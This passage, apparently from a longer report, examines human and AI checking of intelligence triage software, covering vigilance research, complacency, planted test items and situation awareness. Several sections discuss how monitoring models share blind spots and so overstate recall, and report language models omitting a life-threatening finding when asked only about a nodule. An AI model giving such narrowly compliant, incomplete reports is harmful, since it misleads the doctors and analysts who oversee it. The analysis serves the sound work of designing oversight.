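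Software can also leave things out when it describes a single item. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, wrote 64 descriptions of chest scans, each containing a lung nodule and a separate life-threatening finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. Four language models almost always mentioned the dangerous finding when asked to report everything clinically significant. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, the two OpenAI models mentioned the dangerous finding in 8% and 9% of cases, and the two Anthropic models in 48% and 53%. The models completed the requested work-up in 91% of cases, so a doctor who checked only what they wrote about the nodule would usually have found nothing wrong.

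Shin answers the objection that the models were only following instructions by noting that people miss things for the same reason. He cites an experiment in which 83% of radiologists searching scans for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla that the researchers had inserted. Models also differ a good deal in how often they leave out such findings. In a smaller test of newer models, GPT-5 left out the dangerous finding every time it gave a valid answer to the narrow request, while Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in at least 83% of cases. Shin used constructed scenarios and had other language models judge most of the answers, so the percentages may not hold for real scans, let alone for intelligence analysis. But an analyst who asks for a summary of a unit's fuel deliveries has reason to open the original messages too, in case one of them mentions new warheads.

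### Is a less accurate checker worth having?

This checking is useful only if the analyst's judgment can improve on the software's. If the software is right more often than she is, her corrections might do more harm than good.

An analyst can catch some of the items the software misses if the two make different mistakes. *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) models a person and an automatic alarm as two noisy channels whose errors are partly correlated. The analyst's contribution depends on that correlation as well as on her accuracy. If the software and the analyst each miss a share *p* of the important items, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, then both miss a given item with probability *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 10%, they jointly miss 1% of important items if their errors are independent and 10% if the errors are perfectly correlated, in which case the analyst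 catches none of the items the software missed.

Sorkin and Woods also found that the alarm setting that works best for the machine alone is not the best for the machine and its human monitor together. Suppose the agency lowers its threshold so that the software catches 95 important items instead of 90 but flags 3,000 items instead of 1,000. Its two analysts now have twenty seconds for each item instead of a minute. If they now recognise 85% of the important items in the queue instead of 95%, the software and analysts together catch about 81 important items instead of 86.

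Experiments on people working with AI further support the objection. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. When the AI was better alone, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations. When the person was better alone, adding the AI raised it by 0.46. In one experiment the paper discusses, AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people with 55%, and the two together with 69%. On pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73%, people scored 81%, and together they reached 90%. The likely explanation is that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the software.

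More capable AI hasn't changed the overall result. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) looked only at generative AI and found that human-AI combinations performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better partner alone. AI agents searched for the studies and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the comparison doesn't establish that dividing the work was the cause.

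These results concern average accuracy. Two other studies from 2026, with some of the same researchers, measured how often people are right when the AI is wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave the same questions to GPT-5-mini and to groups of human raters. The model got 68.9% right and the groups 49.9%, but on 8.9% of all the questions the groups were right and the model was wrong. Someone who always knew which to believe would have scored almost 78%. When the researchers chose between the answers by comparing the model's confidence with the raters', they scored only 69.3%, which was little of the possible gain.

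Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found a larger opportunity for people to correct AI on tasks related to overseeing it. Human groups were right and Claude Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all items. This figure probably overstates people's advantage, because the researchers deliberately chose tasks that were hard for AI. On questions the model got wrong, the groups' accuracy was 36.7% when raters had not seen its suggested answers and 20.6% when they had. The raters were recruited online and had no special expertise, so trained analysts might be less swayed by the suggestions. Still, an analyst who samples discarded items should probably judge each one before she sees its score.

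For triage, the objection is strongest when the analyst reviews flagged items, because she can dismiss one that the software correctly flagged. It is much weaker when she reviews discards. If she picks out a worthless discard, the agency loses a few minutes checking it, and if she overlooks an important one, it stays discarded. Even an analyst less accurate than the software can therefore raise recall by reading discards, though she is limited by the time it takes to read 9,900 of them for each important item.

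### Software that checks software

Another model could read all 99,000 discards every day. Shin tested this on a small scale by giving a different model 24 of the narrow nodule reports with the original scan descriptions and asking which critical findings the reports had omitted. It identified the dangerous finding in all 24, but raised three false alerts in 24 matched cases that had no such finding. At that rate, checking every discard would produce about 12,400 false alerts a day, twelve times the length of the flagged queue. The sample is too small to estimate the rate precisely, and an agency could set a stricter threshold for alerts. But this check seems better suited to drafted reports, which are few enough for an analyst to follow up every alert.

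The other model may also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. A majority vote among many models doesn't solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the correct answer.

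People appear to share fewer of a model's errors than another model does. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of people and models, and 0.60 between those of Claude Sonnet and Gemini. If these correlations held for triage, and each checker missed 10% of important items, the software and a person would both miss 4.7% of them, while the software and another model would both miss 6.4%. Adding more models with the same overlap helps little. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) estimates that *n* reviewers with correlation ρ are equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.60, ten models are equivalent to about 1.6 independent reviewers, and adding more would never raise that above about 1.7.

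Choosing models that differ should help, though the evidence is thin. In the simulation in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026), four checkers with independent blind spots lowered the floor on the system's errors from 0.25 to 0.14. Random checks of 40% of the items lowered it only to 0.22, because most of the checked items fell outside the blind spot. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code and documents written by one model. Two reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. But two reviews by the strongest of the other models did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer.

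Shared errors are especially misleading if the agency uses another model to estimate recall. Suppose the triage software and the monitoring model each catch 90 of the day's 100 important items, and analysts confirm everything the monitor finds. The agency can estimate the software's recall as the share of the monitor's 90 items that the software also flagged. If the two models' errors are independent, the software will have flagged 81 of the 90, which gives the correct recall of 90%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.60, it will have flagged about 86, and the agency will put recall at 96%. It will believe that it misses four important items a day when it misses ten. If a change in slang then causes both models to miss more items, the estimate may hardly change.

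Bainbridge suggested "alarms on alarms" for rare events that operators must notice quickly, but she also asked who would notice when an alarm stopped working. If a monitor raises no alert for a month, the software may be healthy, or the monitor may have failed in the same way as the software. Adding another model to check the monitor raises the same question about that model. At some point the agency needs a check that doesn't rely on a model's judgment, such as planting test items itself or having people read a random sample of discards. An analyst who reads 480 random discards a day will find only about one missed item a month, but she can find items that both the software and the monitor missed.

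## Attention to rare events: the vigilance decrement

An analyst who samples 480 discards a day opens about 9,900 items for each important one. The sampling calculations assume that she recognises it when she opens it. Psychologists have studied tasks like hers, called vigilance tasks, since the Second World War. Their best-known finding, the vigilance decrement, is that people detect fewer rare signals the longer they watch.

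### Mackworth's clock

British airmen patrolling over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips that indicated German submarines. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of how vigilance research applies to tank crews, reports that the airmen missed more blips as a flight went on, though they were well trained and had good reason to try hard. The Royal Air Force asked for a study, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of the task.

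Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the experiment Mackworth published in 1948. A six-inch pointer moved round a plain white face, one step every second. It skipped a step twelve times in 20 minutes, so about one movement in a hundred was a signal that the participant had to report. Some people watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours separated by a half-hour break. Detection fell after the first half-hour and stayed low, but people who took the break recovered completely.

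Shalev calls the fall drastic. *Vigilance and Target Detection* puts it at about 10% after 30 minutes, with a slower decline over the rest of the two hours. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of the field's first 75 years, reproduces curves from three laboratories that showed people about 30 signals an hour. In one, detection fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, it fell from around 70% to slightly above 50%, over 80 minutes in one and two hours in the other. These losses are serious, but people still detected more than half of the signals. Bainbridge's claim that nobody can keep up effective attention for more than half an hour is stronger than this evidence supports.

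Two variations on the two-hour watch are harder to interpret. In one, participants were also waiting for instructions by telephone. After an hour, a single message encouraged them to try harder, and their detection rose sharply. In the other, a second display showed an aircraft entering a danger zone, where participants had been told to expect more signals, but this had no effect. The telephone message may therefore have worked by interrupting the watch rather than through its content.

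Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 later studies of simple visual signals and was scathing about their methods. Participants had little practice, few studies established how well people detected the signal when they were fresh, and averages over 10 to 30 minutes hid the period of fastest change. He called the decrement "more presumed than established". He still found a loss, essentially complete in about 35 minutes, but it was small for stationary signals such as a spot of light. Moving signals gave larger losses, which he attributed to tired eyes. Mackworth's pointer was a moving signal, so part of the decrement Mackworth found may have little to do with attention.

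### Two ways to miss more signals

In signal detection theory, an observer might start to miss signals because her sensitivity falls or because her criterion rises. The theory assumes that every item she examines gives her some amount of evidence that it is a signal. Signals give more evidence on average than harmless items, but the two overlap because some harmless items look suspicious and some signals look harmless. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion is the amount of evidence she requires before she reports a signal.

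Let *c* be the criterion's distance above the average for harmless items. If both kinds of evidence follow normal curves of the same width, then:

- hit rate = Φ(*d*′ − *c*)
- false-alarm rate = Φ(−*c*)

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below *x*. The hit rate is the share of signals she reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items she reports. The table applies this to an invented watch of 1,000 images, 20 of which show a missile launcher.

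| | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Launchers caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 2.5 | 5% | 80% (16 of 20) | 49 |
| Later, with lower sensitivity | 2.0 | 5% | 64% (13 of 20) | 49 |
| Later, with a stricter criterion | 2.5 | 1% | 57% (11 of 20) | 10 |

The number of launchers an observer detects can fall by much the same amount for two reasons, so a manager also needs to count false alarms to tell which applies. If false alarms stay at 49 while detections fall, the observer has become worse at telling launchers from other objects, and rest or a clearer display might help. If false alarms drop to 10, she can tell launchers from other objects as well as before but has become more reluctant to report them, and she may only need an instruction to report doubtful cases.

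This test works badly when false alarms are very rare, as they are in most vigilance experiments. For example, if an observer with a sensitivity of 4.0 adopts a stricter criterion and her false-alarm rate drops from 0.1% to 0.01%, her hit rate falls from 82% to 61%. In 1,000 images, she makes about one false alarm before the change and probably none after it, so the researcher can hardly detect the drop in her false-alarm rate. If he treats that rate as unchanged, he will calculate that her sensitivity fell to about 3.4, although it is still 4.0.

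Lapses of attention cause a similar confusion. Suppose the observer in the table keeps her sensitivity of 2.5 but daydreams for a quarter of the watch and reports nothing during that time. Her hit rate drops to 60% and her false-alarm rate to 3.75%. The formulas then give a sensitivity of about 2.0 and a slightly stricter criterion, although neither changed while she was paying attention.

### What changes during a watch

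Researchers began to apply signal detection theory to vigilance in the early 1960s. Broadbent and Gregory found that observers became stricter about what they reported as a signal, but Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that they became less sensitive. By 1977 John Swets, one of the theory's developers, judged that a stricter criterion was the consistent result and often explained the whole decline in detections. When sensitivity did fall significantly, he wrote, it fell by about 20%.

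According to *The vigilance decrement*, Parasuraman (1979) tested when people lose sensitivity by having them listen to sounds at either 15 or 30 a minute. Some had to detect a tone within a burst of noise, so everything they needed was present at once. Others had to notice when a tone was slightly louder than usual, which meant comparing it with a remembered standard. Hits and false alarms declined in every group, but sensitivity fell only when people had to compare tones from memory at the faster rate. An analyst who compares today's satellite image with her memory of yesterday's is therefore more vulnerable to this loss than one who views the two images side by side.

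The largest synthesis, published by See and colleagues in 1995, pooled 42 studies from 1980 to 1992, containing 138 experimental conditions. Sensitivity declined in the great majority of conditions. The average effect size was 0.73 standard deviations, and the median was 0.55. When people compared brightness or loudness from memory, the predicted effect rose from near zero at the slowest event rates to about 1.0 at the fastest, close to one event a second. In some other kinds of task, the effect was slightly smaller at faster rates. See and colleagues concluded that the loss of sensitivity was much more common than earlier researchers had believed.

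Thomson and colleagues challenged this conclusion in 2016, arguing that modern experiments produced too few false alarms to distinguish a loss of sensitivity from a stricter criterion. They had people watch a stream of words for the names of four-legged animals. For one group, they replaced some of the everyday objects in the stream with lures, which were animals that don't have four legs, and this produced more false alarms. Sensitivity appeared to fall when they analysed all the words, but when they compared only the four-legged animals with the lures, the loss of sensitivity disappeared and the stricter criterion remained. Fraulini and colleagues replied the next year that the argument had its own methodological problems, and *The vigilance decrement* agrees that the argument ignored large parts of the literature.

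Newer methods have not settled the matter. McCarley and Yamani (2021) varied the strength of the signals and found evidence of lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses. Another team applied their method to data from a large earlier study and found that lapses better explained the apparent loss of sensitivity. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) argue for the criterion explanation in a conference poster, *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*. The stricter criterion is the best established of the three changes. A real loss of sensitivity seems likely in fast tasks that rely on memory, but the 1995 figure of 0.73 probably overstates it.

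### Why detection falls

Resource theorists hold that watching uses up mental capacity faster than the watcher can restore it. Grier (2003) cites studies in which people rated vigilance tasks as a substantial mental burden on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about perceived workload. The theory fits the finding that fast event rates and reliance on memory make the decline worse. It also fits an experiment by Fisk and Schneider, described in *Vigilance and Target Detection*, in which people practised a detection task for several hundred trials until it became nearly effortless, and then showed no decrement. The effect of the telephone message in Mackworth's experiment is hard to explain with this theory, since a short call shouldn't restore a depleted capacity.

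The older view is that watchers have too little to do, so their alertness drops and their minds wander. Gawron's *The Watching* (2019) reviews evidence that detection is poorer when the body is less aroused, and that caffeine, nicotine and loud noise all reduce the decrement. Jumping spiders also detect fewer targets as a session goes on, and caffeine reduces their decline too. But Gawron quotes Warm, Dember and Hancock, who conclude that "under load is a myth" because vigilance tasks are rated as demanding and frustrating. These ratings don't fully refute the older view. Watching a pointer may be exhausting because so little happens to hold one's attention, and people who find it exhausting may let their minds wander. Margondai and colleagues cite aviation research in which automation increased pilots' mind-wandering, which fits the evidence for lapses.

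Another explanation is that watchers learn how rare the signals are. Participants usually train with frequent signals, so they begin the real task expecting too many and report too often. As they discover the true rate, they report less. Craig (1978) analysed 30 published studies and found that the number of reports tended to move towards the number of signals. Gawron also describes a "vicious circle", in which a stricter observer misses weak signals, concludes that signals are even rarer than she thought, and becomes stricter still. This explains the change in criterion well, but not why a half-hour break should restore performance, since a break gives watchers no reason to think signals have become more common.

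A stricter criterion may also be the right response to rare signals. Signal detection theory gives the best criterion as a likelihood ratio, β, which is how much more likely the evidence should be to come from a signal than from a harmless item before the observer reports it. Gawron gives the formula, which in words is:

β = (harmless items ÷ signals) × (stakes on a harmless item ÷ stakes on a signal)

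An item's stakes are the value of a correct decision about it plus the harm of a wrong one. Suppose the stakes of an important item are 100 times those of an unimportant one, and the analyst's sensitivity is 2.5. In the flagged queue, which has about ten unimportant items for each important one, the best β is 0.1, and she should catch 98% of the important items and wrongly forward 37% of the others. Among the discards the best β is 99, so she should make almost no false alarms but will catch only 28% of the important items.

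An analyst reading discards with perfect concentration could therefore still miss most of the important items among them. If she caught 28% of them, she would find one about every fifteen weeks instead of once a month. If the agency assumed she had caught them all, it would estimate that the software missed about three important items a day rather than ten, and that its recall was 97% rather than 90%.

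*The vigilance decrement* concludes that no single theory will explain the whole effect, and that several causes probably contribute at once, to different degrees. This mix of causes matters to an agency because a rest break can restore tired attention but won't persuade an analyst that important items are common among the discards.

### Complacency is a different problem

The vigilance decrement is a decline in attention over the course of a watch, and it can occur when watching is a person's only task. Complacency means checking automation less often than its real error rate warrants. It tends to appear when people have other work and have had little reason to check the automation.

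Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced 'Complacency'*, gave people a simplified flight task in which they steered and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The gauges developed 16 faults in each ten-minute block, and participants were supposed to catch any the automation missed. For some people, the automation's reliability was constant, at either 14 or 9 faults out of 16. For others, it alternated between these levels every ten minutes. People with the variable automation caught 82% of the faults it missed, while people with the constant automation caught 33%. People in both conditions did well when monitoring the gauges was their only task, so the faults were not simply hard to see.

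A detection rate of 33% doesn't by itself prove complacency, because someone with three tasks may be right to look seldom at the one that automation handles. Looking seldom is harder to defend when the automation misses seven of 16 faults, but a fair judgment would require knowing how often an ideal operator should look. The difference between 33% and 82% does show that operators check automation less when its record is steady than when it is uneven, even when their other tasks are the same.

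In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996), the automation failed only once in a 30-minute session, either near the beginning or near the end. People with other tasks to do were less likely to catch a late failure than an early one. Complacency and the vigilance decrement may therefore combine, since a person who has stopped checking the automation also becomes less likely to notice a failure by chance as time passes.

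Triage software is likely to produce this kind of complacency because the analyst also has assessments to write. If the software flags about the same number of important items every day, she has no more reason to question it than participants had to question automation whose reliability never changed.

### Which of an analyst's jobs are watches?

In the flagged queue, 9% of the items are important, compared with about 1% of the pointer's movements in Mackworth's test, but this higher rate isn't enough to make the queue safe. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, 56 people watched a stream of images for the occasional one that stayed on the screen longer. Detection fell over time even though the targets made up 10%, 15% or 20% of the images.

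A more important difference from that experiment is that the queue's items wait for the analyst. The images in the experiment lasted about a second, so a moment's inattention could lose a target for good. In a 1971 survey, Broadbent concluded that detection doesn't decline when the signal remains visible. The analyst can look away from an open item and return to find it still there. She also works at about one item a minute, far slower than the rates at which Parasuraman found losses of sensitivity. She may get tired and careless over 500 items, but the vigilance decrement is not the main reason to worry about her.

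Live drone video is much closer to Mackworth's clock. A man who crosses a courtyard is visible for a few seconds, the analyst can't control when he appears, and she may have to compare what she sees with her memory of the scene. If software handles the video first and sends her short clips that she can replay, it removes many of the conditions that produce the decrement. She then makes a series of decisions instead of keeping a continuous watch, which people do badly. Critics of triage seldom mention this benefit.

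Reading random discards falls in between. The items remain available until the analyst reads them, so brief lapses matter little, but important items are about a hundred times rarer among them than skips were among the movements of Mackworth's pointer. Even without drowsiness, detection suffers once the analyst learns, correctly, that almost nothing in the pile matters.

Noticing that the software has failed resembles the laboratory tasks even less. If it fails once every three months, a supervisor works about 500 hours per failure, whereas Mackworth's participants saw 36 signals an hour. Nobody can extrapolate a half-hour curve to failures that rare. Research on complacency is a better guide, and the experiment with a single failure suggests that an agency should not rely on an analyst with other work to notice a change in the software's output without help. The agency should use counts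 of flagged items, planted tests and samples of discarded items to alert her when she needs to look.

### Laboratory watches and working ones

These experiments may underestimate how well people perform at work. Participants typically have a few minutes of practice, no career at stake and a signal that means nothing to them. Gawron reports that newly trained operators show a much larger decrement than experienced ones. Real displays also tend to be more complex. In several experiments by Adams and colleagues, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for hours with little or no decrement, though they missed signals throughout. Other complex tasks made the decline worse, and according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, researchers haven't reconciled the results.

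*The vigilance decrement* adds that researchers made their tasks less realistic so they could measure sensitivity. They needed false alarms for the calculation, so they chose faint signals or asked for a confidence rating after every event, neither of which an ordinary lookout encounters. A decrement measured this way may be of little use in predicting how many missile launchers an agency's analysts will miss in routine work.

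The objection is right about the size of the effect, but the problem remains. It was first noticed in trained crews on dangerous patrols, who had far more at stake than any student volunteer. Laboratory tests are also easier than real watches in some respects. They rarely last more than two hours and include plenty of signals, whereas Noyes notes that wartime radar operators worked eight-hour shifts.

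A simulation of drone work comes closer to such conditions. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013) had people spend four hours supervising several largely automated vehicles that needed input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants were distracted for almost half the time. But the second-best performer, who scored only 1% below the best, was distracted for nearly a third of the session and checked back periodically. Distraction harmed performance less than a vigilance theorist might expect, probably because the vehicles could go without input for a short while. An analyst who supervises software might do as well by checking it at fixed times as by trying to watch it all day.

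### Breaks and shorter watches

Breaks from watching are the simplest remedy, and good evidence supports them. In Mackworth's experiment, a half-hour break restored detection completely. In 1958 Jenkins interrupted people for 30 seconds every five minutes, about a tenth of the watch, and this greatly reduced both the fall in detection and the slowing of responses. For live video, an agency could have two analysts alternate between half an hour at the screen and half an hour of other work.

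Putting two people on the same watch is less reliable than it sounds. Gawron cites Wiener's study of mid-air collisions in which both the pilot and the air traffic controller had failed to notice the danger. Each may have relied on the other, and both faced the same rare event. Breaks do not help an analyst whose problem is a strict criterion or too much confidence in the software, because someone who has learned that discards are worthless will still believe it after a break.

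### Planted test items

An agency can change what the analyst expects by adding items that look important but whose status it already knows. Airport security does this with threat image projection, software that inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of passengers' bags. After the screener responds, or fails to, the software reveals that the threat was not real. Screeners get regular feedback, and their managers learn what share of the planted threats the screeners catch.

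Feedback on missed signals and false alarms is one of the better-supported remedies for the decrement, but Gawron considers it difficult to provide in the real world, where nobody knows what the watcher missed. Planted items make feedback possible in at least some cases, because the agency knows where they are. If it hides ten a day among the 480 discards an analyst reads, it will have about 200 results in a month, enough to estimate her hit rate on that kind of item to within about seven percentage points. It could then adjust its estimate of the software's recall to account for the important items she overlooks.

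The planting should also make her less strict. With ten important-looking items among 480, the best β falls from 99 to about 0.5 if she treats planted items as seriously as real ones. At a sensitivity of 2.5, her hit rate would rise from 28% to 94%, but her false alarms would also rise, from about one every two days to about 80 a day. She would report more doubtful cases without getting any better at telling important items from worthless ones, and the extra reports are worthwhile only if the agency has the capacity to check them.

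Gawron is wary of introducing false signals, which she calls "akin to crying wolf" because they can mislead an operator about the system's condition. The evidence she cites is mixed. In a traffic-monitoring study, operators did better when both hit and false-alarm rates were high, but in a radar simulation, irrelevant signals greatly slowed responses to real ones.

Findings also differ on what happens once frequent signals stop. Gawron reports that newly trained operators show less of a decrement if signals were rare in training, which suggests that heavy use of planted items could make analysts' vigilance decline more once the planting stops. But several studies in *Vigilance and Target Detection* found that people trained with frequent signals did better in later tests, whether signals were then common or rare. Both could be true if frequent signals raise overall performance but also make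 the decline steeper. An agency would be wiser to keep planting items at a modest rate than to use many in training and then stop.

Bainbridge knew that people often suggested raising the signal rate artificially to overcome vigilance problems, but she warned against doing this by increasing the rate of computer failure, because "the operator will then not trust the system". Her objection doesn't apply to a planted gun in an airport scanner, which tests the screener without making the X-ray machine fail. Nor does it apply to a planted item in the flagged queue, because the software is supposed to send important items there.

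Among the discards, the distinction is less clear, because an important item there looks exactly like a mistake by the software. An analyst who found ten a day and didn't know that her agency had planted them would conclude that the software was missing about 2,000 important items a day. The agency therefore has to reveal each planted item soon after she responds to it, as airport screening does, and it must in any case remove the item before someone puts it in a report. Bainbridge's worry about trust also needs qualifying, because some loss of trust is useful if the analyst has been trusting the software too much. In the 1993 experiment, people monitored automation much better when its reliability varied in front of them.

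The hardest part is making good test items. An agency can plant a picture of a known missile or a message in last year's slang, but not evidence of a weapon nobody has imagined. Analysts may also learn to recognise the planted items, and a high score would then reflect skill at spotting fakes.

### Returning to manual work for a while

People also monitor automation better when they have recently done its job. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, used a flight task like the one in the 1993 experiment. Partway through, some participants took over the engine gauges by hand for ten minutes before the automation resumed. Afterwards they caught more of its failures than people who had used automation throughout. Bainbridge had suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift, mainly to preserve skill, and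 this experiment gives another reason to do so.

The direct equivalent in intelligence work would be for an analyst to read unsorted items for ten minutes. She would mostly be reminded that raw intelligence traffic is dull, because at one item a minute she would come across an important one in only about one of every hundred sessions. Participants in the flight task had plenty to do by hand, because the gauges developed 16 faults in ten minutes.

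A mixed batch would be more useful. The agency could take 60 items, half flagged and half discarded with scores close to the threshold, and hide the software's decisions. The analyst would sort them in an hour and then compare her choices with the software's. Each disagreement would give her a reason to examine the software's decision, without anyone having to make the software fail. It is uncertain how often she would need to do this, because the 1996 experiment measured the benefit over minutes, and her software may run for months between failures.

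## Losing track of the situation: out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity

Out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity is poor knowledge of the current situation that results from software handling it. An analyst who regularly sorts mixed batches may stay alert and keep her judgment sharp but still not know what a particular army unit did last week. An analyst back from three months' leave has much the same problem. She is attentive and reads an intercepted message as well as before, but she doesn't know who has moved, which radio stations have gone quiet or what now counts as a normal day.

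### Why operators came in early

Bainbridge called this kind of knowledge "working storage". An operator running a plant keeps in mind the results of his own predictions and decisions rather than raw readings. He may have forgotten the temperature at ten o'clock, but he knows that he opened a valve then and expects the temperature to settle by half past. This knowledge takes time to build up, so operators of manually controlled plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over an automated plant quickly can act only on minimal information until he has had time to check and think.

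Analysts build up similar expectations. If a unit asked for fuel on Monday, an analyst who follows it may expect a convoy by Thursday, and she will notice if none appears. Without that expectation, she has no reason to think about convoys.

Endsley and Rodgers (1997), in *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload*, describe the broader term, situation awareness, as perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. An analyst following a missile unit might know that its stations sent 600 messages yesterday, understand that this is twice the usual number and probably means the unit is preparing for something, and expect the launchers to leave within two days.

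Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, list lost awareness as one of four consequences of removing people from direct control, along with lapses of vigilance, complacency and the decay of manual skill. These overlap, since someone who stops looking at a display also loses track of what it shows. But lost awareness seems to have been the main problem in one near-crash they describe. A Boeing 747's autopilot used the rudder to compensate for a gradually failing engine, and the pilot didn't know about the engine until the autopilot itself failed. The jet stalled and fell thousands of feet, but the crew recovered it just above the ocean, so they evidently still had the manual skill to fly it.

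People can also lose track of the automation itself. Slides by SA Technologies, Endsley's company, give the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992, possibly because the crew entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. An analyst makes a similar mistake if she believes the software still covers a radio network that it stopped recognising in March.

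### How researchers test what people know

Endsley measures situation awareness by freezing a simulation at an unexpected moment, blanking the screens, asking people what was happening and comparing their answers with the facts. Endsley and Rodgers adapted this method for 20 experienced air traffic controllers in Atlanta, who watched re-creations of 14 real errors in which controllers had let aircraft come too close together. Each re-creation covered the ten minutes before the error and stopped twice, two minutes before the error and when it happened. The controllers received a map without aircraft and had to mark where each aircraft was, how high and fast it was flying, and which pairs were on course to come too close.

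When workload was high, the controllers appeared to pay less attention to some aircraft and details to keep track of the more important ones. The study had no comparison group that actively controlled the traffic, so it can't establish what controllers lose by watching passively. But it suggests that experts' mental pictures of a situation are selective even when all the information is in front of them. Unlike a controller who has seen the whole screen, an analyst who receives only flagged items can't choose which of the other items to ignore, because she hasn't seen them.

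Endsley and Rodgers cite a finding that 88% of major airline accidents associated with pilot error involved a problem with situation awareness. This is weak evidence that lost awareness causes accidents, because an investigator who knows what the crew missed can nearly always describe it as lost awareness. The breakdown is more useful. The crew had failed to perceive something in 72% of those accidents, to understand it in 22%, and to project what would follow in 6%. One reason people fail to perceive something is that the information never reaches them, and a supervising analyst normally doesn't see 99% of the traffic.

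### When the expert system failed

*The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) reports the experiment that later authors cite most often on this problem. People made navigation decisions for a car with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from specialists' knowledge. Some people decided everything themselves, while for others the system decided everything. For the rest, the system recommended a choice, acted once the person agreed, or acted unless the person objected. The researchers measured people's awareness by asking them about the situation. They then made the expert system fail and timed how long people took to decide for themselves.

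Lower awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and people lost less awareness when they kept more control. The loss was mainly in comprehension. People who had used the automation knew the basic facts about as well as those who had worked by hand, but they understood less well what those facts meant for the task. They had evidently looked at the information, so inattention is an unlikely explanation. Lost skill is also unlikely, because they had used the expert system for only one experiment.

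Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone watching a program choose a route doesn't need to work out what each piece of information implies for that choice, as they would if they were choosing it themselves. This is plausible, but the experiment varied how much the system did, which may have changed more than how actively people thought. The delay would hardly matter to an analyst with an afternoon to spare. The loss of comprehension is more worrying, because it suggests that an analyst who is given the messages she missed won't immediately have the understanding she would have gained by working through them.

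### Does more automation always mean less awareness?

Kaber and Endsley tested ten levels of automation on 30 university students, who had to eliminate as many coloured boxes as they could before the boxes reached the centre of a display. In some trials, the automation returned full control to the students three times, at random, for a minute each time. While the automation was working, the students eliminated the most boxes when they planned what to do and the computer carried it out. They eliminated fewer when they and the computer planned together.

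In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) found that people recovered worse from automation failures in a task of this kind if the computer had been carrying out the actions for them, even though that arrangement had helped most in normal operation. But people had better awareness and a lower workload when the computer chose between the options, which is difficult to reconcile with the navigation experiment. Perhaps the screen was so busy that people who no longer had to choose had more time to look at it. If so, automation can improve awareness when it frees people to look at the same situation. Triage software doesn't free analysts to look at the traffic it discards.

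*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments and ranked each system by its degree of automation. The degree is higher when a computer does more of the work at each stage, and when it moves from gathering information to analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. With more automation, people and machines together did better in routine operation, but people were less aware of the situation, and they did worse when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller the tree, the harder it falls. The harm seemed most likely when automation went from analysing information to choosing actions.

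That ranking probably makes triage software look safer for situation awareness than it is. It puts triage software on the safer side of the boundary because the software only selects what people read, and it puts software that drafts key judgments on the riskier side. But an aid that analyses information in a cockpit or control room usually leaves the original readings on display, whereas triage software removes most of the source material from view.

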